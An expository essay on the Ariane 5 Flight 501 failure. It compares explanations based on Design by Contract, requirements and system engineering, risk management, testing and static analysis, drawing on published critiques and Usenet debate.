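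Jézéquel and Meyer think that Design by Contract would "probably" have prevented the crash, though they warn that such judgements are risky after the event. They describe three ways it could have helped and give them very different weight.

A compiler option can make a program check its preconditions automatically during testing. "Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" says this might have caught the error. It would have done so only if a test had pushed the horizontal bias (BH) past its limit, and nobody had tested the inertial reference system (SRI) on the Ariane 5 trajectory.

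The checks can also stay on in flight and raise an exception when a precondition fails. Jézéquel and Meyer expect that the project would have switched them off to save processor time. Leaving them on would not have helped by itself, since the SRI had to shut down after any exception.

Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on review. Eiffel's tools can extract each routine's preconditions and postconditions from the code without its instructions, giving reviewers a short list of what each routine needs. They expect that the quality assurance team on a project as concerned with quality as Ariane would have concentrated on these conditions and checked every call against them. They believe this would have revealed the mismatch immediately.

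Their case therefore depends mostly on what people would have read and checked before the flight, and much less on Eiffel. A comment in the Ada code could have stated the same limit, although Eiffel makes such statements easier to extract and test. The web version ends with the slogan "Reuse without a contract is sheer folly!" In the printed column, they advise a little more mildly that rewriting software is probably safer than reusing it without a specification.

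The software consultant Tom DeMarco agreed with them in a letter to the magazine, which Jézéquel and Meyer quote on the Eiffel site. DeMarco thought that a reasonable contract mechanism would almost certainly have caught the problem and that almost no other defence was likely to. The second claim goes too far, because the board had identified a ground test that would have exposed the failure. Ken Garlington's *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* also disputes the first claim, arguing that the evidence for it is insufficient.

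### Deriving the condition from the code

Jézéquel and Meyer take it for granted that an engineer would know which precondition to write. Baber (2002), in *The Ariane 5 explosion as seen by a software engineer*, shows how to calculate it by starting from the desired result and working backwards. Baber reduces the conversion to one instruction:

y := int(x)

Here x is a floating-point number, y is a 16-bit signed integer, and int turns a number into a neighbouring whole number. The desired result, or postcondition, is y = int(x).

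The standard rule for finding the precondition of such an instruction is to take the postcondition and replace y with the expression that the program assigns to it. This gives int(x) = int(x), which is always true, so the rule puts no limit on x. This happens because an ordinary precondition guarantees a correct result only if the instruction finishes, and a conversion that stops with an Operand Error never finishes.

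Baber therefore uses a stricter rule, which also requires the new value to be one that y can hold. Now int(x) must be a 16-bit signed integer, which leads to the condition

−32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767.

Baber does not assume that int always rounds down, so the upper limit is exactly 32,767. A value of 32,767.4 would fit if int rounded it down to 32,767, but would fail if int rounded it up to 32,768.

Baber calls this an almost trivial use of proof techniques and suspects that the programmer knew the number had to stay within some range. He complains that the engineers did not derive such restrictions systematically, document them or trace them back to the values from which the program had calculated x. The first criticism is too harsh, since the engineers had identified BH as a variable at risk. The other two agree well with the board's findings.

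Since x is BH / LSB and BH depends on horizontal velocity, the limit on x is also a limit on how the rocket may move while alignment is running. No instruction in the SRI can enforce that limit, so someone who knows the rocket has to check it.

Jézéquel and Meyer omit this step in their column, describing the mismatch as one between Ariane 5 software and the Ariane 4 routines it called. But the alignment code that called the conversion also came from Ariane 4, so a reviewer who checked only that call would have compared two pieces of Ariane 4 software. The condition would have helped the Ariane 5 team only if it appeared in the specification of the whole SRI.

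### Contracts for whole components

A precondition applies to a single call, but the SRI needed a condition covering about 40 seconds of a rocket's movement. Computer scientists have developed a more general theory for such cases, in which a contract states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees if that assumption holds.

Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, present this theory with industries such as carmaking and avionics in mind, where one company assembles parts from many suppliers. They observe that designers often rely on hidden assumptions about other parts of a system, which nobody can check against the facts. They want contracts to make these assumptions explicit and to settle who is responsible for what, as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between the companies.

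*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives exact definitions, starting from the set of all behaviours that a model can describe. For a rocket, one behaviour could be a complete record of a flight, including how the rocket moved and what its equipment did at each moment. A component is the set of behaviours it can display. A property, such as "the rocket never exceeds a certain speed", is the set of behaviours that satisfy it.

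A contract C = (A, G) consists of two properties, the assumptions A and the guarantees G. The rest follows from comparing sets, where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the behaviours common to both":

- An environment E is compatible with the contract if all its behaviours satisfy the assumptions: E ⊆ A.
- A component M implements the contract if it meets the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold: M ∩ A ⊆ G.
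- A contract C = (A, G) may replace another contract C′ = (A′, G′) if it accepts at least the same environments and guarantees at least as much: A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

A stronger guarantee is a smaller set, because fewer behaviours satisfy it. The replacement rule also relies on a convention that G includes every behaviour outside A, so a component cannot break its contract once its assumptions have failed, just as the courier is free to refuse the 8-kilogram package.

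Meyer applies the same replacement rule to routines. A new version may require less of its clients or guarantee them more, but not the reverse, because clients written for the old contract would get less than it guarantees. Lidström and Gurov (2021), in *An Abstract Contract Theory for Programs with Procedures*, prove that contracts for individual routines fit into the general theory. They leave exceptions, the mechanism that stopped the SRI, for future work. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) still uses the theory's pair (A, G) and its replacement rule.

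The formal theory came too late for the engineers of Ariane 5, since Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) were still developing their general model a decade after the accident. But engineers can write down a component's assumption without the theory. The theory is mainly useful here for separating what changed between the two rockets from what stayed the same.

### The SRI written as a contract

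A real contract for the SRI would list many assumptions, about temperature, vibration and power supply among other things. The part that matters for Flight 501 is short:

A: while alignment is running, the rocket moves in such a way that −32,768 ≤ BH / LSB ≤ 32,767.

G: the SRI sends correct attitude and velocity data throughout the flight.

Although BH is an internal value of the SRI, the assumption is about the environment, because the rocket's movement determines how large BH becomes. The SRI cannot make the assumption true. *Contract Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), states the general point: "Components cannot constrain their environment."

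Let E₄ be the flights that Ariane 4 could make and E₅ those planned for Ariane 5. Then

E₄ ⊆ A, but E₅ ⊄ A.

In the earlier example with steady growth, A holds for any rocket whose horizontal velocity grows at most 3.75 times as fast as Ariane 4's. Ariane 5's grows faster than that, so A does not hold for it.

The software and its relation to the contract did not change. If M ∩ A ⊆ G was true on Ariane 4, it was still true on 4 June 1996, because the accident happened outside A. The environment did not meet the contract's condition, so the contract gave no reason to expect correct data. The SRI did not have to fail as soon as it was moved from Ariane 4. It worked for 29 seconds after lift-off, and a component may happen to work outside A for an entire mission.

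The second SRI did not help because its software relied on the same assumption. Two units with different software might have relied on different assumptions, so a flight that violated one unit's assumption might still have satisfied the other's.

The replacement rule gives the test that the Ariane 5 project needed. The project wanted a guidance unit with the same guarantee G on all the flights in E₅, and the SRI's contract could meet that need only if E₅ ⊆ A, which was false. Meyer's usual case is a new routine for an existing client, but the same comparison applies to Ariane 5, which was a new client for an existing SRI.

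Engineers could have removed the mismatch by changing either the software or the trajectory. Capping BH or switching off alignment at lift-off would have made A true for this conversion on any trajectory. The project could also have left the SRI unchanged and restricted the rocket to gentler trajectories, though hardly anyone would limit a new launcher's flight path to keep one value within 16 bits.

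A reviewer needs both sets to discover that E₅ is not contained in A. Someone with only the Ariane 5 trajectory would know how fast the rocket would move but have no reason to think that the SRI had a limit, while someone with only the line `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` would not know whether Ariane 5 would exceed that limit. A reviewer with both would still need to know how BH depends on velocity. An engineer could work that out from the SRI's code, but finding this kind of relationship is much harder for a component that has learned its behaviour from data.

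The assumption would have been most useful if stated in terms of the rocket's movement, so that engineers who had never heard of BH could compare it with the trajectory. The supplier, which knew the software, could have made this comparison after receiving the trajectory, as could Aérospatiale, which knew the trajectory, after receiving the restriction. But the SRI's specification contained neither the trajectory nor the restriction.

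## The view that system requirements and risk review failed

Jézéquel and Meyer wanted the limit on BH written next to the code that converted it. Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, thought the mistake came earlier. In his view, the engineers responsible for the rocket's whole computing system had never worked out what that system would have to handle, and the programmers could not have done this for them.

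### Why the range of BH was a matter of physics

Le Lann distinguishes variables that are private to a program from external ones, which the program shares with its environment. A counter that records how often a loop has run is private, and a programmer can find its highest value by studying the program. Horizontal velocity is external. Its highest value depends on the engines, the rocket's mass and the planned path, so a programmer cannot find it by studying the SRI's code. This is also true of any variable that depends on an external one, as BH did.

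Le Lann concludes that choosing 16 bits for BH was a decision about how much room a physical quantity needs, like choosing a fast enough processor, and was not the programmers' to make. In his view, their conversion worked, as the Ariane 4 flights had shown, but someone else should have told them how large its results could become.

A thought experiment supports this. Suppose that, to save time, the engineers had built the conversion into a special-purpose chip with the same 16 bits of storage. Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and Le Lann expects the board would have reported a hardware design error. He considers that conclusion as meaningless as the one about software, because in both cases a correct procedure produced a correct result that did not fit in the available storage.

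The thought experiment shows that the word "software" adds little to the diagnosis, but it doesn't rule out a design error. A chip that stops a guidance unit whenever a number is too large is also badly designed. Lions partly concedes the point by describing software as "an expression of a highly detailed design".

A programmer also doesn't need to know a variable's range to decide how the software should handle values outside it. The SRI's software capped BV, and it could have capped BH without anyone consulting a trajectory. The engineers who designed that software had considered BH and decided to leave it unprotected. Le Lann's description of programmers who could only follow an incomplete specification fits the shutdown rule better, because the supplier did take that rule from its specification.

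### The faults Le Lann finds in the system engineering

Le Lann uses "system engineering" to mean splitting a large problem into smaller ones that separate teams can solve, and proving that correct solutions to the small problems add up to a correct solution of the large one. Civil engineers check a bridge's plans before building, and good concrete can't make up for a bad plan. Le Lann divides the work into three stages and finds ten faults across them.

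Requirements capture turns the client's description of the task and its environment into a complete and unambiguous statement of the problem. One of the three faults at this stage was that nobody listed the conditions under which each SRI function should run. Such a list would have included the need to stop alignment at lift-off. Without it, the engineers who designed the SRI's scheduling had no way to guess that they should stop alignment then.

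At the design stage, engineers choose the modules and prove that together they solve the problem. Le Lann finds five faults at this stage. One is that nobody had matched every message that could reach the OBC with a program to handle it. Doing so would have shown the designers that the OBC needed one program for flight data and another for error reports, and the OBC would not have steered by a diagnostic pattern. Le Lann admits that this would not have saved Flight 501, which had no attitude data left to steer by, but considers the fault a danger to later flights.

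Dimensioning means choosing numerical values, such as memory sizes, processor speeds and how many units of each kind to carry. One of the two dimensioning faults was the assumption that BH would stay between about −2^15 and 2^15. A team following Le Lann's method would have listed horizontal velocity as an external variable, then asked a space or flight engineer for the possible ranges of that velocity and BH on Ariane 5.

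The part about BH would have been harder to answer than Le Lann suggests. A flight engineer could have supplied the velocity, but only someone who knew the SRI could have worked out BH from it. Le Lann may have overlooked this because he believed that BH went to the OBC and determined the nozzle commands, a belief that is hard to reconcile with the board's account.

Le Lann also suggests that checks in the OBC would have compensated for the missing check on BH in the SRI. But the SRI stopped while converting BH, before it had a converted value to send, so a check in the OBC would have come too late. Le Lann's argument about external variables still holds, because BH depended on the rocket's velocity whether or not it left the SRI.

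Under Le Lann's method, a team may reuse an existing design if the problem it solved was at least as demanding as the new one. This rule is close to the replacement rule for contracts. Both approaches would have ruled out using the SRI unchanged for the same reason, and they differ mainly on who should have noticed the problem.

Le Lann's research group had developed a method of this kind and applied it to avionics, aircraft landing systems and nuclear safety systems, so Le Lann, like Meyer, had a stake in the diagnosis. Le Lann doesn't blame the Ariane engineers for working without such a method, since these methods had only recently emerged. The claim that one would have prevented the loss assumes that the team using it would have listed every relevant variable, but people can overlook a variable even when the method requires a complete list.

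### Why a second identical unit did not help

The other dimensioning fault was the number of SRIs. Let n be the number of units and f the number of failures the system must survive. If a failed unit simply goes silent, one working unit is enough, so the designers need

n ≥ f + 1.

Two SRIs can then survive one failure. But a failed unit may also keep sending wrong data. If one SRI indicates that the rocket is on course and the other that it is 20 degrees off, the OBC can't tell which to believe. With three units, it can follow the two that agree. In general, the working units have to outnumber the failed ones:

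n > 2f.

Le Lann requires this stricter condition when designers have not specified how a unit can fail. The Ariane project had implicitly assumed that a failed SRI would go silent, but the active SRI sent its diagnostic pattern instead. With n = 2 and f = 1, the project did not meet the condition, since 2 is not greater than 2. Le Lann contrasts this with the US Space Shuttle, which had four redundant computers and a spare.

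Both conditions help only if no more than f units fail, and that is a reasonable expectation only if the units fail independently. A simple model shows why. Let p be the probability that a given unit breaks down by itself during a flight, and q the probability that the flight triggers a fault shared by all the units. The probability of losing every unit is then roughly

pⁿ + q.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently and that a shared fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling all the units at once. The risk of losing every unit is then about 101 in a million with two units and about 100 in a million with three. The third unit hardly helps because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault. For two unmodified SRIs on the trajectory of Flight 501, the probability that a shared fault would disable both was practically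 1.

Le Lann makes the same point without the numbers. A shared fault, once triggered, disables every unit whatever the values of n and f. Le Lann concedes that more SRIs of the same type would not have saved this flight, so the complaint about their number concerns other possible failures. To guard against shared faults, Le Lann says designers must either prove that the requirements, design, dimensioning and implementation contain none, or use units that differ from one another.

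Different units can still share a mistake. In a newsgroup discussion in March 1997, Ken Garlington agreed with the objection that two teams working from the same bad requirement will both get it wrong, and gave Ariane 5 as an example. The example is only partly convincing, because although the missing trajectory made the mistake easier to make, a second team might still have capped BH or stored it in a larger variable. But both teams would have had to follow the shutdown rule in the specification.

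Le Lann accuses the board of ignoring the weakness of identical units, because its report calls the redundancy "considerable". The criticism is unfair, since the board also warned about faults in software that both SRIs share. They disagree about the remedy, as the board mainly wanted to limit the damage from such faults.

### From ten faults to one

In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduces the ten faults to a single cause, which is that nobody had specified that alignment should stop after lift-off. He describes Flight 501 as the only flight of an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that had the new technology but still needed alignment in flight. Only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that the function was unnecessary on Ariane 5, whether it was hardware or software, new or reused. Flights 502 and 503 succeeded with the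 function switched off, so correcting its code could not explain their success.

Le Lann calls this omission the root cause because no other cause precedes it. But the omission did not lead to the shutdown rule, and without that rule the SRIs could have kept supplying attitude data. The note's assumption that Ariane 4 needed alignment after lift-off is wrong, so an Ariane 4 engineer could also have asked for the function to stop.

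The lesson from the single cause is also narrow, because engineers can switch off only the functions that nobody needs. If the overflow had occurred in the attitude calculation, which the rocket needed throughout the flight, someone would still have had to compare the variable's range with the trajectory to prevent it.

Peter Ladkin, whom Le Lann thanks for help in presenting the argument, calls it "compelling" on the web page *The Ariane 5 Failure* and says a causal graph of the accident supports it. Karsten Loer drew the graph from the events in the board's report, so it can help check Le Lann's reasoning but can't reveal causes that the board missed.

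Ladkin had already classed the accident as a requirements error in 1998. Johnson and Holloway (2006) quote his argument in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*. Ladkin argues that the software met the Ariane 4 requirements it was written for, but that nobody transferred these to the requirements for Ariane 5. The Ariane 5 requirements therefore did not state that BH had to stay in range, although the software still depended on it. They did describe how the rocket would behave, and this behaviour took BH out of range. Ladkin sees this as a conflict between an unstated requirement and the stated ones.

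This view explains how the SRI could meet its specification and still fail. Its weak point is the assumption that there was a known requirement to pass on. Nobody seems to have worked out how large BH could become in flight, so engineers may have had to discover the requirement first.

The classification also helps to explain the gap in testing. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, a set of lecture slides, points out that Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function in flight, so there was no requirement for it and therefore no test. Sommerville's conclusion that there was no possibility of discovering the problem goes too far, because Ariane 5 did require attitude data throughout the flight. Testing that requirement with the real SRI on the new trajectory would have exposed the overflow, even if the testers did not know about BH.

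### How much the label explains

Johnson and Holloway quote Ladkin as part of a trend they distrust. After an accident, people easily reason that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so a requirement must have been missing. This reasoning can turn almost any failure into a requirements failure. Ladkin had also written that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, based partly on a study that he admitted had "become folklore".

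The share of failures traced to requirements depends heavily on how people classify the failures. Johnson and Holloway compare a survey of more than 1,000 bug reports, which traced 24% to requirements, with an earlier one of more than 16,000, which traced only 8%. They attribute the difference to the classification schemes. The survey that found 24% used nine broad categories, and the other used several dozen.

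Their main example is an engine failure on a Boeing 717 shortly after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. Both redundant channels of the engine's electronic controller had failed, one because bits had changed in an unused part of its memory and the other because solder joints had cracked. The memory fault could look like a requirements error, since the designers had misjudged the conditions in which their software would run. The cracked joints were a hardware fault that new software requirements would not have fixed, and both channels were exposed to it because they used the same type of resistor pack and went through the same heating and cooling. About three weeks later, the aircraft's other engine lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels of its controller.

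This warning applies less to Ladkin's reading of Flight 501 than to the 90% claim. The board found that the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements, so it was not just inferring from the accident that something was missing.

That finding also counts against Le Lann's complaint that the board's conclusions and recommendations focus almost exclusively on software engineering. The board criticised the specification, the tests and the reviews as well as the code, and Le Lann would count much of this as system engineering. Le Lann also says the board did not inspect the system's design, but the board reviewed the electrical system and the OBC and put the results in its restricted technical report. The complaint is fairer when applied to the board's formal verdict of software errors, because someone who read only that could easily conclude that better programming was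 the main remedy.

### Nuseibeh's five readings and a decision that went out of date

Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, collected the interpretations of the board's report then circulating among software engineering researchers. Bashar Nuseibeh, who worked at Imperial College London, found that each group explained the disaster in terms of its own speciality:

| Speciality | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
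| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | The code did not handle a number too large to convert | Better programming practice |
| Design | The exception rule allowed only for random hardware failures | A design in which software exceptions could not halt working units |
| Requirements | Alignment kept running although no Ariane 5 requirement called for it | Better analysis of changed requirements, with every function traced to one |
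| Testing | Nobody tested the SRI on the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory | Ground tests by suppliers or at acceptance |
| Project management | Reviews included no outsiders, and code and documents often disagreed | Closer cooperation, with clear authority and responsibility |

Nuseibeh accepts all five claims. His colleague Jeff Kramer pointed out that the people making them were researchers, and that practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

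Nuseibeh adds a sixth reading, which concerns the decision to leave BH unprotected. The engineers had put a low processor load ahead of robustness. Nuseibeh thinks this decision was right at the time but became wrong when the requirements changed. Nuseibeh prefers to call the loss a failure of risk management because the project never reviewed a risky decision as it evolved.

Calling the decision to leave BH unprotected "right at the time" is generous, because the engineers seem not to have known how large their margin was. This makes Nuseibeh's point harder to put into practice, because engineers can review a decision properly only if they know what made it safe. A useful entry in the project's risk list might have read: "BH is unprotected because Ariane 4 builds up horizontal velocity slowly; reconsider if the trajectory changes." A precondition would have stated the limit on BH, but not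 the event that should prompt a review. Nuseibeh agrees with Jézéquel and Meyer that more precise specifications could have helped reveal such dependencies.

### Who must recheck the assumption, and when

The label matters because it determines who has to do the checking. If the loss was a programming error, a programmer should protect the conversion when writing it, and that protection will work on any trajectory. If it was a system-engineering error, the engineers responsible for the new rocket must state the conditions each component will meet before anyone adapts or writes the software. If Nuseibeh's diagnosis is right, whoever is responsible for a risky decision must reconsider it whenever its basis changes.

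Le Lann's later note is most useful on who should do this. Ariane 5 engineers already knew when alignment should run and how large horizontal velocity could become. Le Lann wanted them to put this in the specifications, so that the rocket's safety did not depend on a programmer remembering to ask. He grants that a good software method might, with luck, have led someone to ask. The designers of the computing system had a similar duty to state how processors could fail and whether both SRIs could fail for the same reason.

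Timing is a harder problem for this view. As O'Halloran noted in the passage that Ladkin quotes, a full specification at the start of the project might still have included quick alignment, which later design decisions may have made redundant. Le Lann's method has a further phase for changes in requirements after a system is in service, but the 1996 paper omits it for brevity. That phase mattered most for an SRI already flying on Ariane 4. Nuseibeh's rule would have prompted a review when the project adopted the SRI, and again when it settled the trajectory or the countdown.

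Someone also had to be responsible for finding the error. Furniss quotes Jean-Marie Luton, ESA's director-general, as saying, "Somebody should have found the error." The partners had jointly decided to leave BH unprotected and to omit the trajectory from the requirements, so no single partner was clearly responsible for either decision. The board's fourth recommendation was that the industrial architect take part in the review of each item of equipment that contains software, which would bring together knowledge of the rocket and of the software.

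## Whether a written precondition would have prevented the loss

Jézéquel and Meyer made the most specific prediction in the dispute, that a precondition on BH would probably have saved the flight. In 1997 programmers and aerospace engineers argued over it for months on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. The longest reply came from Ken Garlington of Lockheed Martin, who had worked on flight control software since 1984 for aircraft including the F-16 and F-22 fighters. More than one of these projects connected an inertial reference system to the flight controls, as Ariane did.

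Garlington (1997) posted a first version in July as *LONG DRAFT* and revised it in March 1998 as *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He asks whether a contract would have been sufficient to prevent the loss, and whether it was necessary. Because Jézéquel and Meyer had written that a contract would "probably" have prevented it, he considers it enough to raise serious doubts and doesn't try to prove that a contract would have failed.

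### Five steps from a precondition to a discovery

Jézéquel and Meyer relied mainly on reviewers who would read the precondition before the flight. Garlington breaks this down into five steps, all of which had to succeed:

1. Someone had to write the precondition, and write it correctly.
2. The reviewers had to have the expertise to see the problem.
3. They had to look for the condition in the code and not only in other documents.
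4. They had to pick it out from all the other preconditions.
5. They had to have the information about Ariane 5 that showed the conflict.

Garlington doubts the first step, that the engineers would have written the precondition, because they thought an overflow of BH improbable and programmers mostly write down conditions that they expect might fail. The person who had misjudged BH might also have been the one writing the safeguard. This is the weakest of his doubts, because the engineers had already listed BH among seven variables at risk and so knew there was a condition to write.

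The second step is harder. Quality assurance teams often consist of people who didn't develop the system, and in Garlington's experience they are better at noticing a skipped procedure than at settling a difficult technical question. The conflict was also between the SRI and the rocket, which a different company was responsible for, rather than within the SRI's software.

People who understood the whole rocket might not have opened the code. Garlington found that senior system engineers often preferred documents in English. The board asked reviewers to read justification documents as well as code, and did not call the code the best place for such information.

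If they did open it, they would have found many preconditions. Advocates of Eiffel answered the first doubt by claiming that their method makes programmers write down even improbable conditions, but that lengthens the list and makes the fourth step harder. Each entry also takes work to check. For BH, a reviewer would have had to trace the value back through every calculation that contributed to it.

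The last step needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had left out of the SRI's specification, so a reviewer working for the supplier could not have made the comparison. A reviewer from the industrial architect could have, but the architect had helped decide to omit the trajectory. Garlington points out that the reviewer might even have been the person who left it out.

A written precondition would "probably" have prevented the loss only if the whole chain of five steps was more likely than not to succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For a better than even chance overall, each step would need about 87%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a team that worked with contracts every day might do better than 87% on most of the steps. But even that team could hardly have done so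 on the fifth unless somebody gave it the trajectory.

### Mistakes in the published precondition

Garlington supports his doubt about the first step with the example that Jézéquel and Meyer published. They wrote it after the accident, knowing what had gone wrong, but it still would not have worked as written.

The version on the Eiffel website declares BH as an integer, so the check would have come after the conversion that failed. The example also lacks a lower limit. Garlington also argues that BH should never be negative because it measures an error. A lower limit of −32,768 would protect the conversion but still allow values that made no sense. The example doesn't show whether the precondition is meant to protect the conversion or to exclude those values.

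The third problem is that the right value for `Maximum_bias` depends on the scaling, so the obvious choice, 32,767, could be wrong. In an appendix, Garlington gives a small Ada program with invented numbers. It maps the range from −25 to 25 onto the full 16-bit range, so that 25 becomes 32,767, and 20, the supposed maximum on Ariane 4, becomes 26,214. With this scaling, a precondition of BH ≤ 32,767 would allow a BH of 30, and the conversion would fail. An engineer who copied the maximum from the system specification could make a similar mistake, because the specification might allow values that the scaling doesn't.

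All three mistakes are easy to correct, and Baber's derivation gives the right condition for the scaled value. But the mistakes show that even specialists can write a precondition that looks right but gives no protection.

### What a failed check should do

Tests with the precondition checks switched on would have found nothing if they used Ariane 4 data. With Ariane 5 data, the unprotected conversion would have raised an exception even without the checks, so the precondition would only have made the cause easier to find.

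Garlington sees a risk in testing software with the checks on and flying it with them off. Checks take time, so removing them changes when each task finishes, and the tests may miss errors that depend on timing. The compiler also produces different machine code without the checks. Garlington had documented Ada compilers that generated correct code with exceptions enabled and incorrect code with them suppressed. Engineers could test both versions, but they rarely have time to test even one completely.

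Nick Leaton, an Eiffel user, replied that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they don't trust. He said Eiffel compilers switch the checks on and off in a very simple way that users had tested extensively. That may be true of Eiffel, but Garlington's cases show that engineers can't take it for granted.

If the checks stay on in flight, someone must decide what the software should do when one fails. Flight software can't stop or wait for a person to decide, and Garlington thinks the right response is often very hard to write. Having a human operator doesn't always solve the problem either. In July 1997 a program failed to convert a database of Internet addresses properly, the operator missed the alarms, and the corrupted data disrupted the Internet for several hours.

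Garlington also sees a risk that the board's advice to keep sending best estimates could hide random hardware faults. A precondition identifies an unacceptable value but doesn't specify how to respond to it, so it doesn't determine whether to follow that advice.

### The replies from Jézéquel and Meyer

Jézéquel collected comments from the debate on a web page and added his own reply. He writes that the column was meant only to interest readers in contracts, and that contracts alone are neither sufficient nor necessary. He thinks it is necessary, however, to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. He also has a good answer to Garlington's third step. A precondition is physically in the code but logically part of the specification, and tools can extract it, so system engineers don't have to read the code. In an earlier post quoted in Garlington's notes, Jézéquel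 had called it an open question whether simple preconditions would be enough for a full-sized mission-critical system, though he was confident they would be.

Meyer conceded less. Samuel Mize, another critic, had complained that the column presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw. In *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper*, Meyer (1997) called such a claim "silly" and denied making it. Mize's reading had some basis, since Jézéquel and Meyer had written that without a precise specification "no one can trust a supposedly reusable component".

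A week later Mize conceded that contracts would probably have helped, "if only because" the method includes reviews and tests. But Mize thought that a normal test would have exposed the fault the first time anyone ran it, and that adding contracts to the test would have made no difference.

Meyer's best argument came three years later, in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* (2000). Once the error behind an accident is known, anyone can name a measure that would have prevented it, so Meyer asks which measures an ordinary, imperfect organisation would have taken without that knowledge. Teams that use Eiffel routinely check calls against contracts, which they can do by reading, without running a test. If a component has no contract, they examine it and write one before reusing it. Meyer thinks the crucial step is to ask about the conditions of use at all, even if the answer may be wrong.

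David Gillon objected in the same discussion that the project had reused a whole guidance unit, not a single routine. He said the engineers assumed that the Ariane 4 requirements, which were in effect the SRI's contract, were still valid. They probably had procedures that could have revealed the error, but thought these were unnecessary. They could have skipped a contract check for the same reason.

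Robert Eachus made a similar complaint in March 1997, writing that the project skipped a requirements review because it expected a full test, then cancelled the test because the software had not changed. This is too harsh, since the Lions report describes extensive reviews and rigorous equipment tests. But the project left the real SRIs out of its simulations partly because it considered them already qualified, and engineers who believed that had little reason to re-examine a written precondition.

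Joachim Durchholz answered Gillon with a sketch of a contract for the whole unit. It describes the rocket and the SRI separately, and guarantees the SRI's position data only while the rocket's velocity stays below 3,600, with no unit given. Flight 501 was travelling at 857 kilometres an hour, or about 238 metres a second, when the SRIs failed, so it would have met the condition in either unit. Durchholz meant the figures only as an illustration, but a useful condition would have had to limit horizontal velocity while alignment was running, and only someone who knew about BH would have thought of that.

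Many of Garlington's doubts concern a precondition in the code and are less serious for one in the SRI's specification. If the supplier had stated a maximum horizontal velocity there, the industrial architect would have had the expertise and the trajectory to check it, and far fewer conditions to read than in the code. The board believed that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict. Wes Groleau, an engineer at Hughes, supported the idea but expected any list of such restrictions to be incomplete, and wanted Meyer to replace "probably would have" with "might have". For a precondition in the code alone, "might have" fits the evidence better.

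### Ladkin's case for an explicit "no handler" entry

Ladkin reviewed the exchange in March 1998. He found Garlington's criticisms broadly correct and Jézéquel and Meyer's argument mistaken, but he reached a conclusion close to theirs for a different reason.

Ladkin partly blamed the programming language, because Ada let programmers leave a conversion unprotected without saying so. He preferred a language that makes them specify what happens when a conversion fails. In such a language, a programmer would have had to write an explicit "no handler" entry to leave BH unprotected. Examiners could then have looked for such entries in the system's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

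This has two advantages over a precondition. The programmer doesn't need to work out the limit on BH, so the scaling mistakes can't arise. An examiner would also have had less to read, because the engineers had left only three of the seven variables unprotected, and would naturally have asked why each of the three "no handler" entries was there.

Ladkin admits that examiners might still skim past an entry. Another difficulty is that the SRI had a prescribed response to every exception, so a programmer could have written "stop the processor" next to BH and met the specification exactly. That might have worried an examiner more than "no handler", since both SRIs ran the same software. But the engineers could have answered that BH had a large margin, and the examiner would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to find out that it no longer did.

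### A test with the actual trajectory

A test also needs the trajectory, but it can reveal the failure even if nobody suspects BH. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure in a simulation using trajectory data from Flight 501. The flight had gone normally until the SRIs failed, so simulating the planned trajectory before launch should have produced much the same result.

This simulation is better evidence than the advocates of contracts could offer, because the investigators showed what the software did when given the right input, while the advocates' prediction depends on what reviewers would have noticed. The simulation doesn't prove that the project would have run such a test, or run it with alignment switched on.

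Garlington gives two more reasons to be confident that a test of the complete system would have revealed the fault. The fault occurred on a normal flight, with no earlier failure to trigger it, so almost any set of tests would have included the right case. It also caused a complete shutdown, which testers could not have overlooked. Many software faults have neither property, and for those the objection that nobody can test everything is much stronger.

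An open-loop test would have been enough to expose the overflow, because the rocket moved as planned until the shutdown. A closed-loop test would also have shown what followed, including the OBC steering by a diagnostic pattern.

### Proving that a conversion cannot overflow

Static analysis is meant to cover all possible runs of a program instead of a selection. The tools used on Ariane software rely on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. They track sets that are certain to contain the program's exact values, and the simplest of these sets are intervals. If the whole interval for a value fits within the range of the variable that will store it, no run can cause an overflow there. Otherwise, the tool raises an alarm.

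Consider a short program that uses Garlington's scaling and an invented rule that BH is half the horizontal velocity, v:

```
BH     := 0.5 * v
scaled := 1310.7 * BH - 0.5
stored := to_16_bit_integer (scaled)
```

The 0.5 in the second line is there because the 16-bit range has one more negative value than positive ones. Suppose that, while alignment is running, v stays between 0 and 40 on Ariane 4 and between 0 and 200 on Ariane 5, in arbitrary units. The tool carries the two ends of each interval through the program:

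| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0 to 40 | 0 to 200 |
| BH | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
| scaled | −0.5 to 26,213.5 | −0.5 to 131,069.5 |
| Fits in 16 bits? | Yes, proved for every v in the range | No, the tool raises an alarm |

The three lines of code are the same in both columns. The proof for Ariane 4 is correct and covers infinitely many velocities, but it doesn't apply to a velocity of 60. By trying different ranges, an engineer could find that the largest safe v is 50, and this limit is the missing precondition, expressed in terms of the rocket's movement.

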